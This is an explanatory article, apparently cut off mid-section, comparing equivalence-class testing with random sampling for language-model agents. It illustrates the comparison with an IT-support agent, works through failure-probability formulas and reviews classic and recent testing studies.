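# Equivalence-class testing of language-model agents: how representative inputs are chosen, and whether they find more failures than random sampling

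## What equivalence-class testing is, and what a language-model agent changes

Equivalence-class testing is a way of choosing test inputs for software. A tester sorts a program's possible inputs into classes, each containing inputs the program should handle the same way, and then tries one input from each class. The idea dates from the 1970s and is still standard practice. The *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level curriculum of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), covers it, and newer tools automate it. *WebMAC* (2026), a framework for testing web systems, derives classes for each parameter of a test scenario and generates tests from their combinations.

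Researchers have begun to apply equivalence-class testing to agents, which are language models that carry out requests by calling tools such as search, email or a booking system. Testers cannot try every request that people might type, so they have to choose which ones to test. They can choose by class or, more simply, at random.

### The method on an ordinary program

An online form might have an age field that should accept whole numbers from 18 to 65. The numbers a person might enter fall into three classes: below 18, from 18 to 65, and above 65. A tester can cover them with one number from each class, such as 10, 40 and 70. The form should accept 40 and reject the other two. *The Art of Software Testing* (2004), a textbook by Glen Myers, gives the general rule that a range yields one class of valid values and two of invalid ones. Classes that do not overlap and together cover all inputs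 form a partition.

Three tests are enough only if, within each class, the program succeeds on every member or fails on every member. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) calls such a class homogeneous. For example, if the form handles 40 correctly, it must also handle 19 and 64 correctly. ISTQB assumes, with little hedging, that if one value in a class detects a defect, any other value in the class should too, so one test per class is sufficient. The textbook's version is more cautious, requiring only classes for which a tester can "reasonably assume (but, of course, not be absolutely sure)" that this holds.

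Early work tried to prove that one input could represent its whole class. Goodenough and Gerhart showed in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. They divided the inputs into classes and proved that one correct answer in a class implied correct answers throughout it. In the same decade, Geller's *Test Data as an Aid in Proving Program Correctness* showed that a program is correct on every input if two conditions hold. The same factors must determine what the program does and what it should do, and the program must give the right answer on one member of each class.

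The age field shows how the first condition can fail. Suppose the programmer typed "greater than 18" where the specification says "at least 18". The form then rejects every applicant who is exactly 18, but the tests at 10, 40 and 70 all pass. To catch such errors, testers add values at the edges of each class, here 17, 18, 65 and 66. Kaner generalizes this in *Teaching Domain Testing*, describing the best representative of a class as a value at least as likely as any other member to expose an error.

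Hamlet and Taylor pointed out that a tester who could show that every class is homogeneous would already have a proof of correctness and little need for tests. Without such a proof, a class may contain both passing and failing inputs, so the tester still has to choose which inputs to try. In practice, a class is therefore an informed guess about where a program's behavior changes.

A program fails on an input when its behavior does not meet its specification, as defined in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998). Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues prefer counting failures to counting faults in the code, because many different repairs can fix the same failure and two teams may therefore list different faults for one program. The failure rate is the share of inputs, in a class or overall, on which the program fails. An oracle decides whether a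 test passed. It can be a rule, a comparison with a known answer, a person or another model. For the age field, a one-line rule is enough. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "oracle" to William Howden in 1978 and notes that a person is the last resort where no automatic check is adequate.

### An IT-support agent and its eight classes

An agent that handles IT requests for a company's staff might have two tools. One resets a password and needs an account name. The other books a laptop repair and needs the laptop's asset number and a time. The agent knows nothing about the sender except what the message contains.

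A tester might split the requests using three divisions: wording, number of tasks, and context. The wording is either technical, using an IT department's vocabulary, or conversational. A request with one task is single, and a request with more than one is compound. Context is complete when the message contains everything the tools need, and partial when something is missing, which makes the request underspecified. Crossing the divisions gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. Each request below is the representative of one class, meaning the input that the tester runs to represent that class.

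| Wording | Tasks | Context | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Single | Complete | Reset the Active Directory password for account jmeyer. |
| Technical | Single | Partial | Active Directory authentication is failing. Reset the account password. |
| Technical | Compound | Complete | Reset the password for account jmeyer and schedule a repair for LT-4471, SSD read errors, Tuesday 10:00. |
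| Technical | Compound | Partial | Reset the password for account jmeyer and schedule a repair for SSD read errors. |
| Conversational | Single | Complete | Hi, I'm locked out again, sorry! My username is jmeyer, could I get a new password? |
| Conversational | Single | Partial | Morning! I can't get in, can you give me a new password? |
| Conversational | Compound | Complete | I've forgotten my password (I'm jmeyer) and my laptop keeps freezing. It says LT-4471 on the sticker. Could someone look at it Tuesday at ten? |
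| Conversational | Compound | Partial | I've forgotten my password, I'm jmeyer, and my laptop keeps freezing too. Could someone take a look? |

All four single-task representatives in this partition ask for a password reset, although a request for one repair belongs to the same classes. An agent that books repairs correctly only when the message also mentions a password would therefore pass all eight tests. A fourth division, by tool, would catch this failure but require more classes.

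### What changes with an agent

Some of the old method still applies unchanged. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that these systems still consist largely of conventional code, and that established tests work directly on the outer layer of interfaces and tool calls. The booking tool's date field has classes, just as the age field does. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) also mocks the model, replacing the live model with prepared behavior so that runs are reproducible. Mocking is a good way to check the software around the model, but it cannot show whether the live model would have picked the right tool for a given request, which is what the eight classes are for.

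Free-text requests are harder to sort into classes than numbers. A program can place an age in its class by comparing it with 18 and 65, but a person or a model has to read a request to place it. The classes may also lack exact boundaries. *GenFair* (2025), a method for finding unfair responses by language models, sorts prompts into young, middle-aged and elderly, with "A young applicant is applying for a loan" as a representative, but no number marks where "young" ends. *TAI3* (2025), a method for testing whether agents interpret users' intent correctly, includes an analysis of two agent benchmarks in which GPT-4o converted each written instruction into the parameters of a tool call and then assigned the values to classes. This restores clear boundaries between classes, but a request can now end up in the wrong class if the sorting model misreads it.

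The borders between classes are also a matter of judgment. "My SSD is dying, please help" uses technical vocabulary in a conversational tone. Whether a request is complete depends on the agent. If the agent has a staff directory, the sender's full name would serve as well as the account name. Ma and colleagues suggest covering task types, linguistic styles and complexity levels, which is close to the three divisions here, but a tester still has to decide where each request falls.

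Well before language models, Kaner argued that which inputs count as equivalent depends on the tester. Experts proposed anywhere from 4 to 140 tests for a classic exercise, a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. Training seems to narrow this range. After 15 hours of instruction, 23 students with no testing experience analyzed a dialog box in PowerPoint, and almost all identified the same dimensions along which its inputs could vary. But they had all taken the same course, and their agreement doesn't show whether their classes matched how the software behaved.

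Kaner defines two tests as equivalent, relative to a particular potential error, if both could trigger it or neither could. This definition is more useful for agents than a general appeal to similarity. For example, the two conversational requests for a single password reset are equivalent for testing whether the agent misunderstands chatty language, but not for testing whether it invents an account name when none is given.

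Frankl and colleagues also assumed a program that always gives the same result for the same input. An agent may reset the password on Monday and, given the identical message on Tuesday, book a repair. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, cite evidence of inconsistent outputs even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove chance from the model's choice of words. For such a system, the failure rate is an average chance of failure. The assumption behind the classes then needs a probabilistic form, such as the one in the course notes *Input Partitioning*, where choosing any member of a class gives the same likelihood of detecting a failure. Even where that is true, one run per class is weak evidence, since a request that fails three times in ten passes a single test seven times in ten.

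Dobslaw and colleagues therefore recommend oracles that combine the verdicts of several runs. A test of a strict requirement, such as a fixed output format, would pass only if no run violates it, while a test of a softer one, such as politeness, would pass if most runs comply. "Never reset the wrong account" is a strict requirement.

Finally, the right behavior may be to ask a question or refuse. The age form should reject 70, but when a request gives only partial context, the agent should ask which account the sender means. The agent cannot complete such a request as it stands, but rejecting it would be unhelpful and guessing could be worse. *TAI3* adds a class for missing or vague values, except when the tool accepts an empty value for that parameter. The agent should refuse some requests even though they are complete, such as "Reset the password for account kbrandt, I need to read my manager's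 email", which no clarifying question would make acceptable. None of the eight classes isolates requests of this kind, so a tester who cares about them has to add a division for what the sender is entitled to.

All this demands more of the oracle. An automated rule can check afterwards whether a password changed, and whose. Deciding whether the agent asked a sensible question usually takes a person or another model, and Ma and colleagues caution that model judges need monitoring for inconsistency and bias. The tester also has to set some policies in advance, such as whether the agent should respond to the last request in the table by resetting the password at once and then asking about the laptop, or by asking first. Either is defensible, but the choice affects the recorded failure rate. The rate also depends on the earlier conversation, because the request is no longer partial if the sender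 gave the asset number and a time two messages ago.

### Random sampling from what, and testing for what

Myers's textbook calls equivalence partitioning "vastly superior" to a random selection of tests, and its third edition (Myers, 2012) ranks random-input testing as the least effective method of all. Hamlet and Taylor used probability models and found that equivalence classes have only a small advantage over random testing unless the tester draws them around likely failures. Any such comparison depends on where the random tests come from, and for an agent they could come from at least three sources.

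Random sampling from real usage means drawing from the requests that staff actually send, so that common requests appear often and rare ones seldom. Frankl and colleagues call this operational testing. Random sampling from a pool of tasks means drawing from a fixed collection, such as a benchmark, whose proportions reflect the interests of the people who wrote it. Random sampling from the combinations of classes means picking one of the eight rows of the table by chance and then finding or writing a request to match. (For ordinary programs, as Frankl and colleagues note, "random testing" often means giving every possible input an equal chance. Free text offers no practical list of inputs to draw from in that way.)

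Whether equivalence-class testing finds more failures than random sampling can depend on where the random inputs come from. Suppose the agent fails on half of all technical, compound requests with partial context and never fails otherwise. Such requests make up 1 percent of real usage, 20 percent of a pool that IT engineers wrote, and one of the eight combinations. Then 100 random tests find on average 0.5 failures if they come from usage, 10 if they come from the pool, and 6.25 if each combination is equally likely. A test set with equal numbers from every class also averages 6.25 failures per 100 tests, which is 12.5 times as many as random sampling from usage, the same as random sampling from the combinations, and fewer than random sampling from the pool.

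Which result is best depends on the purpose of the test. Frankl and colleagues distinguish between finding failures so that developers can remove them and estimating how reliable the software is in use. A sample from usage is the right one for estimating reliability, because it gives an average failure rate of 0.5 percent for the agent, whereas the estimate from the pool would be 10 percent. But it works poorly for finding failures here, because 100 requests from usage would miss the weakness entirely about three times in five.

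The two aims can also conflict over what to repair. Suppose the invented agent has a second weakness and fails on 2 percent of conversational, single-task requests with partial context, which make up 60 percent of usage. These failures would affect 1.2 percent of all real requests, more than double the share affected by the first weakness. But a test set with equal numbers from each class would reveal the second weakness only once in 400 tests on average, while random sampling from usage would reveal it about once in 83. Frankl and colleagues make the general point that a method that finds more failures may deliver less reliable software if those failures hardly ever occur in operation.

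However, their analysis treats every failure as equally serious, which is hard to accept for an agent with access to people's accounts. Hamlet and Taylor criticize classes but make an exception for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that they first appear in real use, when it is too late. A tester can build a class specifically to look for these failures. A sensible first class would be requests that try to persuade the support agent to reset someone else's password, even if such requests are rare in the log.

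## When one test per class beats the same number of random tests

The chance that a small set of tests reveals at least one failure depends on how often the agent fails in each class and on how many tests each class receives.

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose an agent fails on a share θ of requests. A random request then passes with probability 1 − θ. If a tester draws n requests independently, they all pass with probability (1 − θ)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

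1 − (1 − θ)^n

For class-based testing, let class i have failure rate θᵢ and receive nᵢ tests. Those tests all pass with probability (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ. Multiplying over the k classes gives the chance that every test passes, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

The overall failure rate θ is the average of the class failure rates θᵢ, weighted by each class's share pᵢ of the inputs from which random tests are drawn: θ = p₁θ₁ + … + pₖθₖ. In this section, those inputs come from real usage unless the text names another source.

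Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, list the assumptions behind the two formulas. The classes must not overlap, the tests must be independent, and each representative must be a random member of its class. For a fair comparison, both methods must also use the same total number of tests. The formulas hold for an agent whose behavior varies between runs if every test is a fresh draw. They do not cover a hand-picked representative, which may be more or less likely to fail than a typical member of its class.

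Researchers also compare methods by the average number of failures they find, which is nθ for random tests and n₁θ₁ + … + nₖθₖ for class-based ones. The two measures nearly agree when failure rates are small, but they can differ, so researchers should state which one they use.

### Two versions of the support agent

Suppose the requests to the IT-support agent fall into four classes by the tasks they contain. The table gives failure rates for two imaginary versions of the agent, one weak on unusual requests and one weak on password resets.

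| Class | Share of usage | Failure rate, weak on unusual requests | Failure rate, weak on password resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One password reset | 70% | 1% | 6% |
| One repair booking | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| One of each | 8% | 20% | 1% |
| Any other combination | 2% | 50% | 0% |

The version that is weak on unusual requests fails on 4.3 percent of all requests and the other version on 4.5 percent, so staff would hardly notice a difference. Four random requests from real usage would reveal a failure with probability 1 − 0.957^4 = 0.16 in the first version and 0.17 in the second.

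With one test per class, the chance of finding a failure depends heavily on where the agent is weak. If it is weak on unusual requests, all four tests pass with probability 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.38, so the chance of finding a failure is 0.62. Random sampling needs 23 tests to match that. If the agent is weak on password resets, all four tests pass with probability 0.94 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 = 0.92, so the chance of finding a failure is only 0.08, slightly lower than with two random tests.

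The reason is that one test per class gives every class a quarter of the tests, whatever its share of usage. The rarest class receives 25 percent of the tests instead of 2 percent, and password resets receive 25 percent instead of 70. This helps if the failures are in the rare classes and hurts if they are in the common one. On average, class-based testing finds more failures than random sampling by

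(n₁ − np₁)θ₁ + … + (nₖ − npₖ)θₖ

Each bracket is the number of tests a class receives beyond its proportional share. For four tests, the sum is +0.59 failures in the version weak on unusual requests and −0.10 in the version weak on password resets.

*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (Nair, James and colleagues, 1998) expresses such gaps as an equivalent failure rate, ρ, a method Chen and colleagues explain. Any set of n class-based tests is exactly as likely to find a failure as n random tests of a program that fails at rate ρ. For one test per class, ρ is 22 percent if the agent is weak on unusual requests and 2 percent if it is weak on password resets.

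The conversion also shows why a run with no failures is hard to interpret. If 100 random tests all pass, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3 percent. If 100 class-based tests all pass, the same calculation bounds ρ, not the failure rate that users experience. The agent that is weak on password resets would pass all 100 tests, 25 per class, about one time in eight. The tester might then report a failure rate below 3 percent, although 4.5 percent of real requests fail.

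### How long random sampling takes to reach a rare class

A class that makes up a share p of usage appears once in every 1/p random tests on average, so the 2 percent class appears once in every 50. A tester who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing that class at least once needs 149 random tests. Class-based testing reaches all four classes in four tests, while random testing takes about 53 on average, mostly because the rarest class takes so long to appear.

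A test that reaches the class may still pass. If half of the class's requests fail, random testing needs an average of 1/(0.02 × 0.5) = 100 tests to find a failure there, while testing the class directly needs an average of two.

These figures assume that the tester knows the rare class exists. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) considers a tester who does not. He compares software testing to an ecological survey, in which a biologist catches specimens and records their species. Ecologists can estimate from the sample alone how likely the next specimen is to belong to a new species, and Böhme uses the same methods to estimate how likely the next test is to show a new kind of program behavior. These estimates depend mostly on the species seen only once or twice. If a tester sorts a sample of real requests and finds many kinds that occur only once, a partition based on that sample is therefore probably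 missing other kinds.

### The simulations that started the debate

In 1978, Thayer, Lipow and Nelson recommended random tests for the final testing of a program, but Myers published a low opinion of random testing the following year. In *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, Duran and Ntafos (1984) compared random testing with testing by class in simulations, and concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective.

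In the simulation, as Hamlet and Taylor describe it, Duran and Ntafos generated imaginary programs with 25 or 50 classes and gave each class one test. Each class had a 2 percent chance of a failure rate above 98 percent, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9 percent. The researchers also chose at random how often ordinary inputs would fall into each class. Class-based testing came out only slightly ahead, even though these assumptions seem to favor it by making most classes close to homogeneous. It took 32 random tests to be as effective as 25 class-based ones, so in that setting sorting the inputs is worthwhile only if it raises the cost of a test by less than 28 percent.

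Hamlet and Taylor doubted the result, so they repeated the comparison with different shares of classes with high failure rates, degrees of homogeneity within classes, and numbers of classes and tests. Class-based testing was always more effective, but random testing was always at least 80 percent as effective. To their surprise, making the classes more homogeneous hardly helped.

Much of this comes from how the model assigned failure rates. It set each class's rate without regard to how common the class was, so rare classes were no more likely to fail than common ones. Hamlet and Taylor then changed the model so that classes with high failure rates tended to be rare, as in the support agent that is weak on unusual requests, and the gap grew. With no link between rarity and failure rate, the chance of finding a failure was 0.68 for class-based testing and 0.58 for random testing. With a strong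 link, it was 0.71 and 0.48.

Another experiment used 24 "hidden" classes, which random inputs seldom reached, and one exposed class. When each hidden class had at least a 1 percent chance that all its inputs would fail, class-based testing was clearly better at low overall failure rates. When that chance was 0.1 percent, random testing was significantly better. Testing rare classes that almost never contain failures takes tests away from the inputs that do fail.

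Hamlet and Taylor also worked out the most that classes of equal size can gain over random testing. The gain is largest when one of the k classes contains all the failures and nothing else. One test per class is then certain to find a failure. Each random test misses that class with probability 1 − 1/k, so k random tests find a failure with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, which is about 0.63 for large k. Random testing is therefore about 63 percent as effective even in the best case for equal-sized classes. A gain this large needs about as many classes as there are inputs per failure, so a program that fails once in 10,000 inputs would need about 10,000 classes, each with its own test.

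Nair and colleagues argued in 1998 that some of the published conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect. The disagreement is limited, since nobody disputes the formulas. The simulations average over hypothetical programs, so their results depend on which programs the researchers choose.

### Proportional sampling never does worse

In 1991, Weyuker and Jeng compared the two methods algebraically instead of by simulation. According to Chen and colleagues, they showed that class-based testing can be much better or much worse than random testing, depending on how the partition distributes the failures. They also found that it is never worse when all classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests. Few real partitions meet this condition. In 1994, Chen and Yu generalized the result to classes of any size, provided that each class receives tests in proportion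 to its size, a method called proportional sampling.

The proof is short. Under proportional sampling, class i receives nᵢ = npᵢ tests, so all the class-based tests pass with probability

[(1 − θ₁)^p₁ × (1 − θ₂)^p₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^pₖ]^n

The expression in square brackets is a geometric mean of the classes' pass rates, weighted by class size. With random sampling, all n tests pass with probability

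[p₁(1 − θ₁) + p₂(1 − θ₂) + … + pₖ(1 − θₖ)]^n

Here the brackets contain the arithmetic mean of the same pass rates with the same weights. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, so the class-based tests are never more likely to all pass than the same number of random tests. The two means are equal only if every class has the same failure rate. Otherwise, proportional sampling is more likely to find a failure.

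One test per class is proportional only when all classes are equally common. With k classes and k tests, proportional sampling gives class i exactly kpᵢ tests, which equals 1 only if pᵢ = 1/k. The four classes in the table do not each make up 25 percent of usage, so the theorem does not rule out one test per class doing worse than random testing, as it does for the version of the agent that is weak on password resets.

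For the shares in the table, the smallest exactly proportional test set has 50 tests, split 35, 10, 4 and 1 among the classes. It finds a failure with probability 0.914 in the agent that is weak on unusual requests, compared with 0.889 for 50 random tests. For the agent that is weak on password resets, the probabilities are 0.900 and 0.899. Proportional sampling is necessarily better in both cases, but the gains are small.

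The gains from proportional sampling are small because it finds exactly as many failures on average as random sampling. When nᵢ = npᵢ, every bracketed term in the formula for the difference between the two averages is zero. The only benefit is that failures are spread more evenly across repetitions of the test, so fewer repetitions find none.

Chen and Yu later proved that only proportional allocation is guaranteed to do at least as well as random sampling. If an allocation is not proportional, at least one class receives fewer tests than its share. Suppose all the failures are in that class and are rare there. Random sampling then places more tests in the class on average and is more likely to find a failure. A tester who knows nothing about where an agent fails can therefore get this guarantee only by allocating tests proportionally.

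Tests often can't be allocated in exact proportion to class size, because each class must get a whole number of tests. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with one test per class and then adding tests one at a time, always to the class with the fewest tests relative to its size. With ten tests and the shares in the table, this gives the classes 6, 2, 1 and 1 tests. The chance of finding a failure is then 0.66 for the agent that is weak on unusual requests, compared with 0.36 for ten random tests. For the agent that is weak on password resets, the chance is 0.33, compared with 0.37 for ten random tests. This looks like a sensible default for a small set of tests, because the loss in the second case is much smaller than the gain in the first.

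The tester needs only the relative sizes of the classes. In *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement*, Leung, Tse and colleagues (2000) repeat others' suggestion to estimate them by drawing random inputs and counting how many fall into each class. For an agent already in use, a tester could sort a few hundred logged requests into the classes. Before launch there is no log, so the tester has to guess the sizes.

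Ntafos, who had taken part in the 1984 study, objected in 1998 that proportional sampling makes the stronger method resemble the weaker one. His simulations showed little difference between proportional and random sampling. They also showed that going from 100 to 4,000 tests raised the chance of finding a failure only from 93 to 99.95 percent, which he considered too small a gain for the extra tests. Chen and colleagues replied that two probabilities close to 1 cannot differ by much, and that the difference between 93 and 99.95 percent could matter a great deal in a safety-critical system. They also denied having called proportional sampling the best method, and described it as the cautious choice for a tester with no information about the failures.

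Running the same number of tests in every class can find more or fewer failures than random sampling, depending on where the agent is weak. With 100 tests of the agent that is weak on unusual requests, 25 tests in each class find 19 failures on average, while random and proportional sampling each find 4.3. If the agent is instead weak on password resets, 25 tests in each class find 2 failures on average, while the other two methods find 4.5. The choice between equal and proportional sampling therefore depends on what the tester knows about the agent.

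### When the tester does not know which class is bad

The guarantee for proportional sampling covers the worst case. In 1999, Gutjahr studied the average case when failure rates are uncertain. He modeled the classes' failure rates as independent random variables with the same expected value. Chen and colleagues report his finding that, with k classes, class-based testing can then be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure.

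An extreme case shows where the factor k comes from. Suppose each class has a small chance μ of containing a fault that makes every request in it fail, and otherwise works perfectly. Suppose also that nearly all usage falls into one class. Nearly all random tests then land in that class, so the chance of finding a failure is about μ, however many tests are run. One test per class checks all k classes, which raises the chance to 1 − (1 − μ)^k, or about kμ when μ is small.

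The advantage is smaller but still substantial when the shares are less extreme. If μ is 5 percent and the four classes have the shares in the table, one test per class finds a failure with probability 0.19, compared with 0.09 for four random tests. Repeated tests of the large class add little because the first one already shows whether that class works.

The important condition is that the tester has no reason to expect higher failure rates in common classes than in rare ones. This is plausible for many agents, since developers see common requests every day and have more chances to fix failures on them. The condition would not hold if the common requests were also the difficult ones, as with an agent that mostly handles long complaints combining several problems and only occasionally a simple password reset. Independence can also fail if a single fault in the agent's instructions affects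 every class, in which case testing the same class again is as informative as testing a new one.

*A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) discusses a proof that limits how much a tester can gain without knowing where a program fails. Even a tester who knows the size and shape of the failing regions, but not their location, cannot reduce the average number of tests needed to find the first failure to less than half of what random testing needs. One test per class does much better than that on the agent that is weak on unusual requests. Repeating the four tests with fresh requests finds a failure within 6.4 tests on average, compared with 23 for random sampling. This does not contradict the proof, because the extra tests happen to go to the classes where the agent fails. The tester either was lucky or chose the classes for that reason, in which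 case the partition contains information about the location of the failures.

### How much a class-based test may cost

All these comparisons give each method the same number of tests, but class-based tests usually take more work because someone has to define the classes and find or write a request for each one. Böhme and Paul calculated how much extra work is acceptable before random testing becomes more efficient in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014).

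They assumed a perfect partition, which favors the systematic method. The inputs in each class either all fail or all pass, and a hypothetical tester tries one input per class, taking the classes in random order. Each of these tests takes c times as long as a random test. The tester aims to show that the program works correctly on a share x of its inputs, and a test counts for its whole class.

The systematic tester makes steady progress, because every test covers a new class. Random testing starts quickly and slows down as more and more tests fall into classes it has already covered. With k classes of equal size, n random tests cover a share of about 1 − e^(−n/k), so reaching the share x takes about k × ln(1/(1 − x)) tests. The systematic tester needs xk tests, which take as long as cxk random ones. The methods therefore break even when

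c = ln(1/(1 − x)) / x

This is about 2.6 for x = 90 percent and 4.7 for x = 99 percent. Unequal classes can make random testing slower, and Böhme and Paul looked for the least favorable program. They found that c can never exceed about

1 / (ex(1 − x))

where e is 2.718. The limit is 4.1 for x = 90 percent and just under 38 for x = 99 percent. If a systematic test costs more than this, random testing reaches the goal sooner on average for every program. At 90 percent, the least favorable program has about 27 percent of its inputs in a huge number of tiny classes, which random tests take a long time to reach.

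Suppose that taking a request from an agent's log, running it and checking the result takes two minutes. To cover 90 percent of the inputs faster than random tests do, a class-based test would have to take less than about eight minutes, including its share of the time spent designing the classes. If the classes are equally common, the limit is closer to five minutes. Many testers could stay within these limits, because running the agent and checking what it did takes equally long with either method. That would be harder if a program checked the results in a second and a person wrote the class-based requests.

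Böhme and Paul derived a second limit for a tester who wants to find as many different errors as possible in a fixed time. If the time is enough for T random tests, there are k classes, and the smallest failing class makes up a share q of the inputs, then c cannot exceed

(T/k) / (1 − (1 − q)^T)

With 100 classes and time for 100 random tests, the limit is 1.6 if the smallest failing class makes up 1 percent of inputs, and 10.5 if it makes up 0.1 percent. A tester can therefore take more time to reach a failing class directly when that class is rarer.

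Real partitions are never perfect, so the true limits are lower. The model also applies only to programs that always behave the same way on the same input. An agent may not, so its tester has to repeat tests with both methods.

### Experiments on ordinary programs

Experiments with real code agree fairly well with the theorem, which predicts modest gains without losses. Chen and colleagues tested published programs with deliberately inserted errors. They divided the inputs into as many equal-sized classes as there were tests and drew one input from each, which is a form of proportional sampling. This raised the chance of finding a failure by about 7.5 percent on average, compared with the same number of random tests from the whole range of inputs. The largest gain was 27 percent, and some gains were too small to be statistically significant. However, inserted errors may differ from the ones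 programmers make.

Reid (1997), in *Software Component Testing*, avoided that problem by studying real faults in a working avionics system of about 20,000 lines of code. To avoid relying on the skill of particular testers, he calculated the exact probability that each testing method would detect each fault. He did this by working out which inputs to the faulty module would reveal the fault, which inputs the method would let a tester choose, and how far the two sets overlapped.

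One test per equivalence class detected a fault with an average probability of 0.33, using 7.6 tests per module. Eight random inputs per module did equally well. So in this system the classes had almost no advantage over random inputs, which needed no design work. Boundary value analysis, which adds tests at the edges of the classes, reached 0.79 with 13.6 tests. Random testing would have needed about 50,000 tests per module to match that.

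Reid later found that three of the faults should not have been in the comparison. The developers' original tests should have caught them, but wrong settings in the test equipment had hidden them. Without these faults, and with the smallest test sets that still covered every class, equivalence-class testing scored 0.16 with 5.1 tests per module. Six random tests did better, and boundary-value testing still scored 0.75.

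The result comes from one system, and every module had already passed tests that exercised each branch of its code. The easier faults were probably gone, so all the methods may have looked weaker than they would on new code. The comparison is still useful because equivalence partitioning and boundary value analysis start from the same classes and differ in where the tests go. The faults in this system were often at the edges of classes, so dividing the inputs into classes helped little when the tester picked a typical value from the middle of each one.

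Class-based testing can give stronger guarantees when the tester can limit in advance which faults are possible. In *Experimental Evaluation of a Novel Equivalence Class Partition Testing Strategy*, Hübner, Huang and Peleska study a method that is guaranteed to find every fault within those limits. The method applies to deterministic systems with a finite number of internal states and outputs. An agent that answers in free text and varies between runs meets neither condition, so its tester has to rely on probabilities.

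### Where the tests should go

Reid's boundary tests worked because they were placed where the failures were. *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and Tse, 1997) proves the general result that, for any fixed partition, moving a test from a class with a lower failure rate to one with a higher rate never reduces the chance of finding a failure. The probability that all tests pass is a product of factors 1 − θ, one for each test, and the move makes one of those factors smaller. For the agent that is weak on unusual requests, moving the single password-reset test to the rarest class raises the chance of finding a failure from 0.62 to 0.81.

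Following this reasoning fully would mean putting every test in the worst class, where four tests would find at least one failure with probability 0.94. Chan and colleagues advise against this because a program usually has several faults, and tests of one class cannot reveal the faults in the others. A tester may also have to show that every function received some testing. Once a tester has found one failure, the chance of finding at least one is a poor guide to choosing further tests.

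To use the result, a tester needs to know only which classes are more likely to fail, not by how much. Chan and colleagues suggest judging this from the complexity of the function behind each class, expert opinion or past failures. Even a partial ranking helps. For the support agent, a tester might reasonably guess that requests with several tasks fail more often than single ones, and that a tool the developers changed last week is riskier than one unchanged for a year. Hamlet and Taylor proposed a similar method called "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program that have failed before, were changed late or were written by an inexperienced programmer.

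According to Leung and colleagues, class-based testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, and finds at least as many on average, if classes with higher failure rates also receive more tests relative to their size. One test per class gives smaller classes more tests relative to their size, so it meets this condition when smaller classes have higher failure rates, as they do for the agent that is weak on unusual requests. For the agent that is weak on password resets, larger classes have higher failure rates, and random sampling finds more failures on average.

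A partition can also be useless however the tester allocates the tests, even if its classes cover every request. Suppose the tester sorts requests by the first letter of the sender's surname. The agent presumably fails equally often in every class, so each θᵢ equals θ and the class-based formula reduces to the random one. Dividing requests by the number of tasks they contain is better only if the agent handles one task more reliably than three.

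In contrast, a single class with a very high failure rate makes a partition valuable even when the other classes are poorly chosen. Chen and colleagues point out that if every class receives at least one test, the chance of finding a failure is at least as high as the highest failure rate of any class, a minimum that random sampling does not guarantee. A tester who isolates requests that fail nine times in ten therefore has at least a 90% chance of finding a failure, however rare those requests are.

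A partition therefore helps find failures when some classes have higher failure rates than others and those classes get a disproportionately large share of the tests.

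## Deriving classes from an agent's tools

A tool's description lists the values the tool needs, and a tester can derive classes from them. The IT-support agent's repair tool needs an asset number and a time, and a request can state each one correctly, state it incorrectly or leave it out. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an automatic testing method on this idea in *INTENTEST*, which they later renamed TAI3.

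Feng and colleagues use ordinary requests from well-meaning users and leave out attacks, privacy leaks and breaches of policy. An agent should carry out a valid request, reject or question an invalid value, and ask for any essential information that is missing.

### From a tool's parameters to classes

For each parameter, or value that a tool needs, a language model sorts the possible values into valid, invalid and underspecified groups. If a tool takes a month as a whole number, 1 to 12 are valid, 0 and 13 are invalid, and "last month" is underspecified because its meaning depends on the context. The model then splits each group into finer classes. For each class, it writes a short description, an example and a text pattern that a program can use to recognize members.

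One tool in the study pays bills. It has five parameters, and the model gave each five classes. For the payment date, an ordinary date and February 29 in a leap year are valid. A date written with slashes and an impossible date such as February 30 are invalid, and a missing date is underspecified.

Every request belongs to one class for each of the tool's five parameters, so the 25 classes do not form a single partition. Crossing the parameters would give a partition of 5^5 = 3,125 classes. TAI3 instead aims each test at one class of one parameter. This takes only 25 requests to cover all 25 classes, but no test deliberately combines, say, an impossible date with a missing amount.

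Classes taken from a tool can also be wrong for the agent that uses it. The bill-paying tool accepts only dates written like 2025-06-15, so 06/15/2025 is an invalid value. But a user who types 06/15/2025 has given a clear date, and a good agent would convert it. A tester who expected the agent to reject the request would record helpful behavior as a failure. Someone therefore has to identify the invalid classes whose values the agent should correct.

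Testers can also use these classes to check the tools themselves. *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, a 2026 framework for evaluating models in realistic interactions, uses one model to call simulated tools with invalid values, such as wrong types and nonexistent IDs, and another to judge the tools' responses against their source code. This check is sensible because a tester could easily mistake a defect in a simulated tool for a failure of the agent.

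### Giving a guest access "tomorrow"

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a smart lock. The lock's tool for letting in guests has parameters for who the guests are, whether their access is permanent, and when it starts and ends. One class contains requests that leave out the hours.

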